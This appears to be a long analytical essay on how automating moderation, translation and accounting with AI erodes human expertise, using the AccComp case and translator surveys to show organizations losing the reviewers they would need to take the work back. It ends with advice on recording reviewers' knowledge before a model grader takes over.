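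heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that large language models had already replaced half of all requests for human review. By the end of 2026, Meta wants the models to handle nine out of ten moderation tasks for certain types of content. Hutchinson (2026) is headlined *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, but the target applies to tasks, and staff numbers could fall by less if the remaining cases are harder and take longer to review.

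Staff numbers have nevertheless started to fall. Social Media Today reports that Meta had about 7,700 moderators for the European Union in March 2026 and about 5,900 in its next report, a drop of 23 percent. TikTok plans to cut 300 jobs in Dublin, most of them in trust and safety, after several rounds of cuts to its moderation team in Singapore, according to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026). TikTok has suggested that some of the work may go to outside companies, so not every lost job would necessarily mean less human review.

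TikTok already automates most of its enforcement. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that automated systems dealt with 93.8 percent of violating content in the EU before any person reviewed it, and that TikTok later confirmed 97.6 percent of those decisions as accurate. If both percentages apply to the 112 million removals TikTok reported, about 2.5 million automated decisions were wrong. The accuracy figure also excludes violations the software missed.

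Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, cancelled planning for a second wave of job cuts the night before the first, according to Reuters' investigation *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026). The cuts were part of Project OT, a plan for small groups of employees to supervise AI agents. Executives had considered shrinking many teams by as much as 60 percent, with cuts in May and November. The plan covered Meta's workforce in general, not moderators in particular. Meta went ahead with the first wave, cutting about 8,000 jobs. It told Reuters that the 60 percent figure came from scenarios for certain teams, as The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* reports.

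Cancelling the November wave of layoffs kept people in their jobs, but it could not restore the teams that Meta had already cut. In November 2026, Meta employees told the Guardian that layoffs had reduced some moderation teams by half or two-thirds (*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences*, 2026). One employee had repeatedly tried to contact teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, relays this account and others from the same story. Employees also said that the AI often missed nuance, particularly outside English, and that users now found it harder to get mistakes corrected.

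These accounts come from a few insiders, some of whom may fear for their own jobs. The group Repro Uncensored recorded 657 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. The increase could reflect more mistakes or more people reporting takedowns to the group. The disbanded teams are a more specific concern, because if Meta wanted to restore human review in those areas, it would first have to find out who used to do the work and whether they were still at the company.

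### The claim of 13 percent fewer mistakes

Meta told the Guardian that its newer AI systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans on average while finding 10 percent more violations. If that holds across its platforms, users are better off with the new systems, and returning to human review would make moderation worse unless the AI later deteriorated. Meta has also reported large gains in particular areas, including an early test in which the AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams and made over 60 percent fewer mistakes.

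The 13 percent figure is an average, so the AI could still do worse in some languages. Suppose human reviewers made 1,000 mistakes, 800 in widely spoken languages and 200 in smaller ones. An AI system that made 570 mistakes in the widely spoken languages and 300 in the smaller ones would make 13 percent fewer mistakes overall but 50 percent more in the smaller languages. The employees' complaints about languages other than English could therefore be accurate even if Meta's figure is correct.

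The figure is also relative. If reviewers were wrong in 10 percent of cases, the AI would be wrong in 8.7 percent, but Meta's statement gives neither rate. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) estimates that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of the content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. But users produce hundreds of billions of items in that time, nearly all of them harmless, and 0.1 percent of 200 billion would be 200 million wrongful removals. To judge the software, an outsider would need to know what share of removals were wrong and what share of violations it missed.

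According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company tests each system against its most experienced reviewers and uses it only after it has consistently performed better than current methods. This is a sensible test, but it compares the AI with people at one point in time. heise online reports that Meta had used Google's Gemini for moderation and then told employees to switch to its own Muse Spark model. Each new model needs a new comparison with experienced reviewers, and if Meta lets too many of them go, it will find it harder to tell whether it needs them back.

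Meta is now also using AI to help measure prevalence, which may make the results more consistent. Human labelling is clearly an imperfect standard. In late 2025, Meta's estimate of how much adult nudity people saw on Instagram appeared to rise because the company had changed how it trained reviewers and organized their work, which affected how they labelled the samples. But if the same kind of model both moderates posts and labels the samples, it could make the same mistake twice, and the estimate would not reveal it.

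### What the Oversight Board has asked for

The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, responded to the March announcement with cautious approval in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, by Aswad, Carozza and colleagues. It said the approach could reduce wrongful removals, improve moderation in neglected languages and expose reviewers to less disturbing material. It also asked for independent oversight, for regular audits of how the systems perform in practice so that people can help retrain them, and for Meta to publish its test results for different cultures and conflict zones.

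On 1 October 2026 the Oversight Board announced that it would develop guidance for the whole industry. The announcement, *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), invites comments on how companies should pass cases to human reviewers, how they should audit the models and how well the models work in languages with little training data. The Board will also draw on confidential early access to Meta's system. The announcement only begins the research meant to produce the "key principles" mentioned in its subtitle.

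The questions are about a system in which the AI keeps working and refers some cases to people. None covers how many reviewers a company should keep in case it has to withdraw the AI altogether. The Board could still take this up, since it has already questioned whether the technology can be trusted in a crisis, when a platform would have the least time to recruit reviewers.

### Which kinds of review people could take back

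An organization that brings back human moderators can realistically restore the earlier mix, in which software handled the clear cases and people handled the doubtful ones. People never checked every post. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) estimates that, with the staff Twitter reported in 2023, its reviewers could have looked at about 1 percent of hateful posts in Spanish and 25 percent in German.

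Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) shows that mixture shortly before the new systems arrived. The table covers Facebook posts that Meta removed in the EU in the first half of 2025. The last column shows how many posts Meta restored for every 100 appeals, although some of those appeals date from earlier periods.

| | Share removed automatically | Other removals | Restored per 100 appeals |
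|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 99% | 62,000 | 27 |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 185,000 | 55 |
| Child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity | 77% | 87,000 | 46 |
| Suicide, self-injury and eating disorders | 68% | 47,000 | 27 |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 470,000 | 12 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 1,156,000 | 17 |
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 607,000 | 16 |

Nudity would be among the easier areas to restaff because reviewers can usually recognize it without understanding the language of the post. In 2025 Meta had about 4,600 reviewers around the world for content of this kind, and it could send the same cases to Dublin or Singapore. The difficulty is volume, because software removed 2.7 million such posts in the EU in six months, and people would also have to check many that turned out to be acceptable.

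Bullying and incitement are harder because whether a remark is a threat or a joke between friends can depend on slang, local politics and who is speaking. In 2025 people still made most of these removals, so Meta had many reviewers with recent practice. The new language models are replacing requests for human review, many of which would have been about bullying and incitement. Earlier automation kept reviewers in practice by leaving them the difficult judgments, but the new systems may take over those too.

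The 2020 figures suggest that bringing back even some trained reviewers can help a great deal with moderating self-injury and child exploitation content. New recruits would take longer because a company must first hire and train them. Meta gives several weeks of training to those who review potentially illegal content. Vendors may also have moved their staff to other clients or closed their offices.

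Keeping reserve moderators in practice can harm them in a way that it does not harm radiologists, because practising on real material means watching videos of abuse. Endoscopists, too, can do more unaided examinations without obvious harm. RMIT describes a consultancy where 140 former moderators had diagnoses of severe post-traumatic stress disorder. This harm is a good reason to automate the worst of the work, and it also means that some former reviewers may not want to come back.

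### Languages with few reviewers or none

Meta argues in its EU report that its size lets it move reviewers quickly to a country with a surge in demand. This works best for languages that many people speak elsewhere. In the first half of 2025, Meta had 3,045 reviewers for Spanish and 2,154 for Portuguese, together about two-thirds of all those it listed for the EU's 24 official languages. It had 635 for German, 11 for Lithuanian, 3 each for Estonian and Latvian, 1 for Maltese and none for Irish.

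A cut of 23 percent would leave the German team with almost 490 people, who could still train newcomers and discuss doubtful cases. The Estonian team has only three people, who at 40 hours a week each can't keep even one desk staffed around the clock. If two of them left, only one person at Meta could check the AI's Estonian decisions against the original posts as part of their job, and no one could when that person was ill or on holiday.

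Meta also publishes the share of automatic removals that it later reversed in each language. For Facebook posts, the share ranged from 5.9 percent in Slovenian to 24.7 percent in Maltese. A low rate could mean that the software was accurate or that few users appealed, so the rates don't reliably show where people are most needed. Meta reversed 6.3 percent of automatic removals in Irish, although it listed no Irish reviewers. Presumably software or people without a dedicated Irish role made those reversals.

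The new AI systems will work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, whereas Meta previously covered about 80 languages. For speakers of the added languages, even flawed moderation may be better than none. But Meta can't compare the AI with experienced reviewers in a language where it has never had any. If the AI fails in one of these languages, Meta will have no former reviewers to call back and will have to recruit its first ones while the failure continues.

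## Whether new experts are still trained: translation

An organization recruiting reviewers needs people who already know the work or beginners it can teach. Both become scarce if machines do the simple tasks that beginners used to learn from. Translators have faced this problem longer than most, because neural machine translation arrived in 2016, six years before ChatGPT.

### From translating to post-editing

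In post-editing, a translator corrects a machine's draft instead of translating from scratch. According to ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025), both language companies and freelancers use machine translation in more than half of their translation work. Post-editing as a separate service is less common. Bowker and Rodrigues (2026), in *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, cite a British survey in which it made up 23.5 percent of translators' work on average. Chinese companies seem to automate more of the work. 樊 (2026), in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？*, a report in the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily, cites the head of a Beijing translation school as saying that companies deliver about 40 percent of translation jobs by post-editing and almost 30 percent by technology alone.

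Post-editing introduces another form of automation bias by changing which errors a person is likely to notice. Suppose a French contract says the supplier "remboursera éventuellement les frais" (may refund the costs), and a machine translates this as "will eventually refund the costs". Someone translating from scratch has to decide what "éventuellement" means before writing anything. A post-editor who reads the English first sees a plausible, grammatical sentence and will spot the mistake only by going back to the French.

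Low pay makes the problem worse because it leaves translators less time to compare the draft with the original. Save the Creators, a campaign website, puts the rate for post-editing at 50 to 60 percent of the rate for full translation. At half the rate, a translator has to work twice as fast to earn the same income. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) describes post-editing as work that translators dislike and that agencies often impose on them. The translators in *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) found uses for AI tools, but problems arose when clients treated the machine's version as nearly finished and wanted somebody to "fix" it.

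### What studies of post-edited texts have found

*Post-editese* (Toral, 2019) compared post-edited texts with translations from scratch in three datasets, and found that the post-edited texts had a less varied vocabulary in all three. The cleanest comparison uses 1,000 sentences of Chinese news that professionals translated into English. The number of different words, as a share of all words, was 4.8 percent lower in the post-edited version, and its sentences stayed closer in length to the Chinese ones. The other two comparisons are weaker because some of the people translating from scratch may have been amateurs in one, and in the other they worked from a different original than the post-editors did.

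Despite their plainer style, post-edited texts had about as many errors as translations from scratch, or fewer, in most of the earlier research that Toral reviews. In one study, participants rated a post-edited software manual as more accurate, although 63 percent preferred the version that a person had translated from scratch. *Post-editing Productivity with Neural Machine Translation* (2019) tested four in-house translators on banking and finance texts. Three of them worked faster when post-editing, and the quality was similar or better. A client who looks only at the finished texts therefore has little reason to pay for translation from scratch.

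In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), a study of specialized texts, translators who started from worse machine drafts tended to produce worse final versions. Experts in natural language processing did better on average, and poor drafts from one of the systems did not seem to affect their results. Perhaps they knew the subject well enough to notice errors in fluent text. If so, when a machine gets worse, general translators may catch fewer of its errors than their employer expects.

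Post-editors also get more practice in some languages than in others. In *DivEMT* (2022), translators left about 25 percent of Google Translate's Dutch and Italian sentences unchanged, but only 3 percent of its Ukrainian and Vietnamese ones. Machine translation has improved since then, so post-editors probably change less today.

All of these studies measure texts or the work of producing them. No study seems to test translators' unaided ability after years of post-editing. Toral's results don't measure that ability, because a translator who accepts the machine's plain wording at work might still write better alone. A proper test would give the same unaided task to translators with many years of post-editing and to translators with few, and ideally compare their results with those from before they started.

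### Fewer ways into the profession

Bowker and Rodrigues invited all of the roughly 2,750 members of Quebec's translators' association to take a survey in late 2025, and 175 completed it. Of the 197 people who answered a question about leaving the profession because of AI, 29.4 percent were considering it and 17.8 percent were undecided. Almost half of the respondents had more than 20 years of experience, and only four had two years or less. Translators who worry about AI may have been more likely to take part, so the true share considering leaving could be lower.

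The survey also asked whether AI had changed people's willingness to supervise students on work placements. Of the 48 respondents who could supervise, 23 were less willing or no longer willing, and seven were more willing. Quebec's association certifies only translators whose degree included a placement, so a shortage of supervisors could limit how many people qualify.

European language companies have also become less likely to take interns. ELIS Research found that the share taking none rose from 25 to 35 percent in a year. Their main reason was still that they lacked the resources or were too small. The average number of students starting a bachelor's programme in translation or interpreting fell from 117 to 102, but translation master's programmes reported no decline.

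*AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), uses interviews with four translators to explain why beginners struggle to gain experience. They used to gain it on cheap, simple jobs, but machines now produce the first draft of much of that work, and clients choose translators with years of past projects. High-end written translation paid 350 to 500 yuan per thousand characters in 2017. Rates of 150 to 200 are now common, and some simple jobs pay 30 or 40.

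Some evidence suggests that the translation profession is not collapsing. About 6.9 million people work in translation in China, and their number is growing by 0.9 percent a year. But 99.1 percent of the country's professional translators now work with AI, so the total is weak evidence of how many could manage without it. A survey of 381 former students by ELTE, a university in Budapest, found that the vast majority of graduates still start out as translators or interpreters. Many newcomers then leave the profession, particularly those who find freelancing difficult.

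### How much of the decline AI caused

Some of the best causal evidence comes from online freelance platforms. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study by Qiao and colleagues that used the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as a natural experiment. After the release, freelance translators completed fewer jobs and earned less on average. Slow changes, such as declining interest in languages, cannot easily explain a sudden drop. However, these platforms have high turnover and little regulation, so they probably react to new technology faster than employers do.

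*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) contrasts findings like these with Danish records, in which Humlum and Vestergaard found practically no effect of chatbots on workers' earnings or hours. That result is an average across many kinds of work, so it could hide a loss among translators.

Causes other than AI also matter. One translator in the Huxiu article runs a company whose revenue halved after the pandemic stopped international meetings in 2020, well before ChatGPT, and foreign firms later cut back their business in China. In Britain, *The Landscape for Linguists in 2026* (2026), a presentation by the Chartered Institute of Linguists (CIOL), warns that falling numbers of language students threaten the supply of linguists. It adds that interest in languages is stronger in many other parts of the world. People there have access to the same AI, so AI cannot fully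 explain the British decline.

Staff cuts at public translation services can also be misleading evidence about whether new translators are being trained. Union Syndicale's *LING Restructuring* (2026) objects to a plan to remove 46 posts from the translation units of LING, an EU language service, and move only 12 of them to a mobile team. But these are support posts, and management justified the cut by citing a change in document format.

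The European Commission's translation department has shrunk slowly, from 1,944 staff in 2024 (European Commission, *Translating for Europe*, 2025) to 1,895 in 2025 (European Commission, *Key figures for 2025*, 2026). Over the same year, the number of pages processed by its machine translation service rose from 764 million to 890 million. The department produced only 2.5 million pages in 2025, so most of the machine's output must be text that no human translator would have handled. Canada's Translation Bureau plans a much deeper cut of a quarter of its workforce by 2030, according to Bowker and Rodrigues.

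### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

The Polish endoscopists had decades of practice before they began using AI, so any skill they lost was one they had already learned. A translator who has post-edited machine translations since graduation may never have learned to translate a difficult contract alone. Both might now do poorly without AI, but the endoscopist could perhaps recover with some unaided practice, while the translator would need the training that earlier beginners got from their first jobs.

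An employer will also find the second problem, workers who never learn the skill, harder to notice than deskilling, because these workers have no earlier results from which to measure a decline. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a similar gap in research. Records of AI use cover huge numbers of users but don't show whether they are learning, and experiments can test learning only in small groups.

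Good work done with AI can make the gap even harder to see. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, says in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* that people can perform well by "borrowing skills from the AI" without developing them themselves.

### An experiment with programmers

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, and gave them up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then worked without AI on a quiz about the library.

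Anthropic, where the researchers did the work, reports that the programmers who had used AI scored 50 percent on average and the others 67 percent. (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17.) The gap was widest on questions about finding bugs, a skill that anyone who reviews AI-written code needs. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to solve them alone, which probably taught them what to look for. They took about 25 minutes and the AI group about 23, a difference that could be due to chance.

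Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group and sorted 24 people by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
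| Left all the coding to the AI | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with a few questions, then left the coding to the AI | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the first three groups averaged about 69 percent, roughly the same as the programmers who had no AI. The other 12 averaged about 33 percent. But the participants chose their own approach, and those who asked questions may have been more curious or more able to begin with. The groups are also tiny, so these results don't show that beginners can use AI safely if they ask for explanations.

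The session took about an hour, and more than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years. So the experiment shows how AI affects learning one new tool, but the effect on a beginner's first years in a profession could be different. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with AI agents, which do more of the work without being asked.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with the option of asking it for help, and then without it again. Those who had asked for help did worse in the last phase. Again, people who ask for help may differ from those who do not, so the help may not have caused the difference. Participants asked more often when help was cheap, as it usually is at work.

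Research on calculators offers some reassurance. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which using calculators improved students' mathematical skills. But a student with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, while a language model can do the whole task. Margondai and colleagues consider it an open question whether generative AI will have the same effect.

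The effect may depend on whether people use AI to support their practice or to avoid it. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of a programming practice site from 2018 to 2025 and checked which of them reached two international contests that ban AI. The results are consistent with the qualifying rounds admitting people who had used AI alongside practice and excluding those who had used it instead of practicing. Both kinds of programmer can produce the same work with AI, so an employer needs to test them without it to tell them apart.

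### How a department runs out of reviewers

A hypothetical translation department has 100 people who can review a translation unaided. Each stays for 20 years after qualifying, and their ages are evenly spread, so five leave every year. Beginners spend five years on simple texts before they can review alone. Five qualify each year, which keeps the total at 100. The department then gives the simple texts to a machine.

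The table shows how many people can still review unaided, depending on what happens to the beginners.

| | Now | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 15 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five still qualify each year | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Current trainees qualify, but nobody after them | 100 | 100 | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| Two qualify each year | 100 | 85 | 70 | 55 | 40 |
| Nobody qualifies from now on | 100 | 75 | 50 | 25 | 0 |

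In the second row, nothing seems wrong for five years, because the department still benefits from training it did before automation. The decline can go unnoticed for longer if staff numbers hold steady. If the department in the last row replaces everyone who leaves with a post-editor, it will still employ 100 people in year 10, but only half will be able to review unaided. Early departures speed up the decline. If eight experienced people left each year instead of five, all of them would be gone within 13 years.

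If the department in the last row notices the problem in year 10 and starts training beginners again, the first of them will qualify in year 15, when only 25 experienced reviewers remain. By then those 25 will have about 25 trainees to supervise, and the Quebec survey suggests many may not want to supervise them.

A single employer could hire experienced people from elsewhere, but this won't work for everyone if the whole industry has automated its entry-level jobs. Not every department needs to keep 100 reviewers, since a machine may have permanently taken over much of their work. In the long run, the number of reviewers equals the number who qualify each year multiplied by the years they stay. If reviewers stay for 20 years, a department that wants 40 needs two people to qualify each year. If training takes five years, the department would need at least ten trainees at any time, and would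 have to set aside enough simple texts for them, rather than the machine, to translate.

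## What reviewers know that no rule records

Even with enough skilled reviewers, a department may be unable to take work back from a machine because nobody knows everything the machine did. An accounting firm discovered this after 2015, when it withdrew software that had handled part of its clients' accounts for years. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues first described what happened in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), then gave a fuller account, after more interviews, in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023). AccComp, their pseudonym for the firm, is probably the best-documented case of an organization taking back automated knowledge work.

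### The work AccComp automated

AccComp is a Finnish firm with almost 1,000 employees, some of whom keep other companies' books. Part of their job is fixed-asset accounting, which tracks how a company's buildings, vehicles and machines lose value. The task is difficult in Finland because accounts and tax returns follow different rules.

Suppose a client buys a machine for €100,000 and spreads the cost evenly over ten years, so its accounts show a €10,000 cost in the first year. If the tax rules let it deduct €25,000 that year, an accountant has to record and track the €15,000 difference. Otherwise the two sets of figures stop matching, and the mismatch becomes harder to trace each year.

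In 2008 AccComp introduced specialized software for this work. The accountants entered each asset's price and depreciation method. The software did the calculations, produced a report that looked just like the official tax form, and drafted answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. Its vendor updated it whenever the law changed. *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (Rinta-Kahila, 2024) notes that the software followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning. The accountants were still legally responsible for the reports, which put them in a similar position to someone who signs off a model grader's verdicts.

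### How the loss stayed hidden

The software was so reliable that the accountants stopped checking its reports. Neither the tax office nor the auditors complained. When the tax office had a question, one accountant pasted in the answer the software had prepared. The reports would have been correct whether or not the accountants understood them, so managers couldn't judge their staff's skill from years of good results.

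AccComp had taken some precautions. It appointed one accountant as "key user", who attended outside courses and taught the others what had changed. The software could also explain how it had reached a figure. But the courses were optional for everyone else, AccComp never assessed what the other accountants knew, and they rarely opened the explanations. They felt that training on new tax rules wasn't relevant to them, since the vendor would build the changes into the software. One accountant, whom the researchers call Amy, recalled tuning out because everything was already "thought out behind the software."

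Amy had not done fixed-asset accounting before AccComp had the software, so she had little manual skill to lose. Like a translator who has only ever edited machine translations, she could do the job well until the software was gone. A more experienced colleague had known how to do the work by hand but became unsure how.

### Why nobody could list what to replace

In 2015 AccComp's management decided to replace several systems with one general accounting system, which had no special functions for fixed assets. The managers didn't realize how much of the work the old software did. The accountants told them which features they wanted, but some requests were not met. The accountants also could not name every feature they needed. The key user, who was unhappy with the decision, left soon afterwards.

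The old software had allocated depreciation differences, like the €15,000 in the example. An accountant recalled talk of a "luxury feature" that the company had decided to leave out of the new system. The people who made that decision had not understood that the feature was the allocation function. Amy said the accountants had not known that the software allocated the differences, or even that somebody had to do it.

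Clients and the tax agency eventually asked why the balance sheets did not match. The sources differ on how long this took. The 2023 paper dates the first questions to some months after the switch, the accountant remembered noticing the problem after a year, and the 2018 paper states that the entries were missing for two years. All three could be right if questions began before anyone found the cause.

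An omission of this kind is harder to catch than a wrong figure, because an accountant may notice that a figure looks odd but can't read an entry that nobody made. A model grader can also have undocumented tasks. Suppose engineers once told the billing grader to hold back any answer that contains another customer's address, but never added this to the reviewers' page of rules. If the company switches the grader off and gives reviewers that page, they will check refund periods carefully but may let the addresses through.

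### How AccComp recovered

AccComp first had to correct its clients' accounts. It hired consultants from the old software's vendor, who traced the missing differences with a spreadsheet and produced correct tax reports. One accountant said the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions. The accountants wanted the automation back, but the managers thought accountants should be able to do this work themselves.

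The accountants then taught themselves from tax regulations, professional literature and the old software's manual. They could still open past client records in the software offline and compare its figures with their own. They also copied its tax forms into Excel and worked backwards from the figures to the rules that had produced them. This was enough for some fairly simple cases.

For harder cases, the accountants worked out solutions together, asked colleagues in other departments how to interpret tax law, and wrote manuals so nobody would have to solve the same problem twice. AccComp ran workshops on example cases and sent the accountants to chamber of commerce courses, which were now mandatory. It kept paying the vendor for help with the most difficult cases.

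By mid-2017, about two years after the decision to withdraw the software, the researchers judged from interviews that the accountants' skills were clearly improving, though nobody had tested them. The recovery took time away from other work. One accountant who used to do mainly general bookkeeping now spent most of her time on fixed assets.

Asatiani, Penttinen and colleagues (2019) report in *Implementation of Automation as Distributed Cognition in Knowledge Work Organizations* that once AccComp's accountants had relearned the process and written it down, the company began to automate the repetitive parts in the new system. According to Rinta-Kahila, the accounting manager still considers the old software highly beneficial and thinks complacency caught the team off guard.

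An organization that withdraws a model grader may find recovery harder than AccComp did. AccComp's accountants could work out the software's logic because it applied the same rules every time, but a language model's verdicts don't follow a formula that someone could rebuild in a spreadsheet. AccComp's vendor was also an expert in fixed-asset accounting, whereas the supplier of a general-purpose model wouldn't know the billing company's refund terms. The company would have to get that knowledge from its own people and records.

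### How much one firm can show

The researchers conducted 25 interviews with 16 people, but only four had experienced the loss of skill themselves. The 2018 paper was based on 18 interviews and included three people who had used both systems. The interviews began in November 2016, after AccComp had withdrawn the software, so the account relies on memory. The papers also differ on how long AccComp had used the software. The earlier paper gives more than a decade, and the later one gives seven years. Seven seems more likely, because the later paper links the software's introduction to a change of accounting system in 2008.

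It is also hard to say how much of the trouble came from lost skill. Even expert accountants would have had more work after losing the automation, and AccComp lost its key user at about the same time. Better planning might have prevented the worst error, since a complete list of the old software's functions would have included the allocations.

The case can't show how often this happens. Esko Penttinen, one of the researchers, says in an interview, *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating and lasting impact* (Athow, 2025), that the team learned of the case from a passing remark and that companies rarely share their failures. Other firms may have hidden similar problems. But researchers would also have had little reason to study a firm that took work back smoothly.

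### The feedback loops behind the loss

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explained what happened by adapting "shifting the burden", a model from the management writer Peter Senge. In this model, a quick fix relieves a problem but makes a lasting solution less likely. For example, someone who is always tired can drink coffee or sleep more. Coffee works at once, so the person puts off changing their sleep and comes to need more coffee.

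AccComp's accountants could make a burdensome task easier by paying close attention and gradually getting better at it, or by leaving it to the software, which helped immediately. As they relied more on the software, they came to assume that all was well and paid less attention. Their skill declined, so they would have found the task harder to do themselves, which gave them another reason to rely on the software.

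The managers were part of a second feedback loop. The software saved time and improved the firm's results, so managers saw no reason to insist on training. The accountants then paid even less attention, and the managers still saw good results.

The researchers divide attention into knowing what the software is doing, keeping one's own knowledge up to date, and checking the results. They suggest that managers watch for lapses in these, because skill itself is hard to measure. At AccComp, a manager could have noticed years earlier that nobody opened the explanations or questioned a report. When the head of the accounting unit eventually asked an accountant where certain figures in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the software's report.

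Bainbridge argued that better automation leaves people with less practice. In the model, it also leaves them with less reason to check, since a mediocre machine's mistakes would have kept AccComp's accountants alert. If the model is right, pressure to maintain skills may have to come from outside the firm, for instance from a professional body, because people inside see only good results. Four practitioners at two other accounting companies found the model convincing, which makes it more credible as a description but does not test its predictions. The model contains no numbers, so a manager cannot use it to work out how much practice would be enough.

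### What organizations forget when people leave

Economists have measured a related problem, organizational forgetting, in which a firm's accumulated experience loses value over time. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* found strong support for it in data on aircraft production. A manufacturer's costs depended on its past experience, but that experience depreciated, and only part carried over to the next generation of an aircraft.

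Such data on whole firms cannot show whether the remaining workers became rusty or the experienced ones left. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, could separate the two because they had records of individual paramedics. They studied ambulance runs for injured patients in Mississippi from 1991 to 2005. Their model calculates a paramedic's useful experience as follows:

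experience now = λ × experience in the previous period + new cases

If λ (lambda) is 1, the paramedic forgets nothing, and if it is 0.9, a tenth of the old experience fades each period. A second number, γ (gamma), measures retention in the same way for the experience of people who have left, which may survive in the firm through the colleagues they taught or the routines they set up.

David and Brachet found that staff turnover contributed twice as much to forgetting as the fading of individual skill. For example, if λ is 0.9, γ is 0.7, and the recent work of new and established staff is equally valuable, a paramedic with 100 cases' worth of experience who stays keeps 90 after one period. If the paramedic leaves, the firm keeps 70. Fading skill accounts for 10 of the 30 lost cases, and the departure accounts for the other 20.

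The ratio may be different for reviewers. Paramedics who stay keep treating patients, while reviewers who stay after a model grader takes over may see few cases, so their skills could fade faster. But the study gives a good reason to worry about departures as well as lack of practice. Monthly exercises for the remaining reviewers will not recover what a former colleague knew about old contracts.

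Forgetting is not inevitable, at least over short periods. The Minneapolis Fed's *is forgetting a problem* describes research on strikes at two aircraft manufacturers. Costs rose slightly around the time of each strike, then quickly returned to normal. Supervisors had replaced the striking workers on the production line, and the economists concluded that a firm forgets less if its managers know how production works. AccComp's head of unit knew fixed-asset accounting very well, but that did not prevent the errors. The difference may be that the supervisors were building aircraft themselves.

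David and Brachet argue that failing to record experience can worsen both kinds of loss, because it leaves existing workers nothing to refresh their memories and new ones nothing to learn from. Hong (2025), in *When does employee turnover matter?*, offers some support. In data on IT projects at 94 US federal agencies, standardized tasks and central authority under a chief information officer reduced the disruption from staff turnover. These arrangements keep some knowledge in the organization when people leave, although standardizing a task involves much more than writing notes about it.

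### Recording what reviewers know before they leave

The best time to record what reviewers know is before a model grader takes over, while they still handle every kind of case. The reviewers who know most may leave once they hear that their jobs will change, as AccComp's key user did. The table shows what the billing company from the earlier examples could record.

| What to record | Example | When reviewers would need it |
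|---|---|---|
| Every task the grader performs | It holds back answers that contain another customer's address | When the company switches the grader off |
| Disputed cases, with reasons | A customer abroad cancelled on the last day; the legal department used the customer's local date because the contract named no time zone | When a similar case arrives |
| Superseded rules, with dates | Contracts signed before March 2024 allow refunds for 30 days instead of 14 | When a customer with an old contract complains |
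| Known grader failures | It approves invented discount codes if the answer also contains a real one | When the company decides which past approvals to recheck |
| People to phone | The former reviewer who helped draft the old refund terms | When the records don't settle a case |

The list of tasks takes the most work because nobody can write down a task they don't know about. The company can have a reviewer handle a sample of cases from start to finish without the grader while a colleague notes each step. The two then compare the notes with the grader's instructions and output, item by item. If they find a step that neither can explain, they should ask the engineers or the supplier while they are still available. The sample has to include work that comes up only once a year, since a trial in an ordinary month could miss it.

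The record of a disputed case is most useful if it includes the arguments on both sides, who decided, and what would have changed the decision. For example, if the contract in the table had named a time zone, the legal department would have followed it. With these details, a later reviewer can tell whether the same answer applies to a slightly different case. A reviewer who spends 20 minutes on each case could write up 150 disputed cases in 50 hours, a little more than a working week.

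The company should keep old rules on file with the dates they applied, because customers may complain about decisions made under them. It should also store past cases and verdicts in a format it can open without the supplier's software. AccComp's accountants could reconstruct some old calculations only because they still had access to the records.

The company should agree in advance with each former reviewer on its contact list what it will pay for a call and which questions the reviewer is willing to answer, and check every year that the phone numbers still work. It can also ask the vendor to commit to providing paid help for a period after the contract ends. AccComp was lucky that its former vendor was still in business and willing to sell its help.

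Someone who did not write the records should then try to use them. The company can give a new employee 20 old cases with the outcomes hidden and note every question the employee has to ask. Each question points to something missing from the records. The company would still need to test separately whether its staff understand the work.

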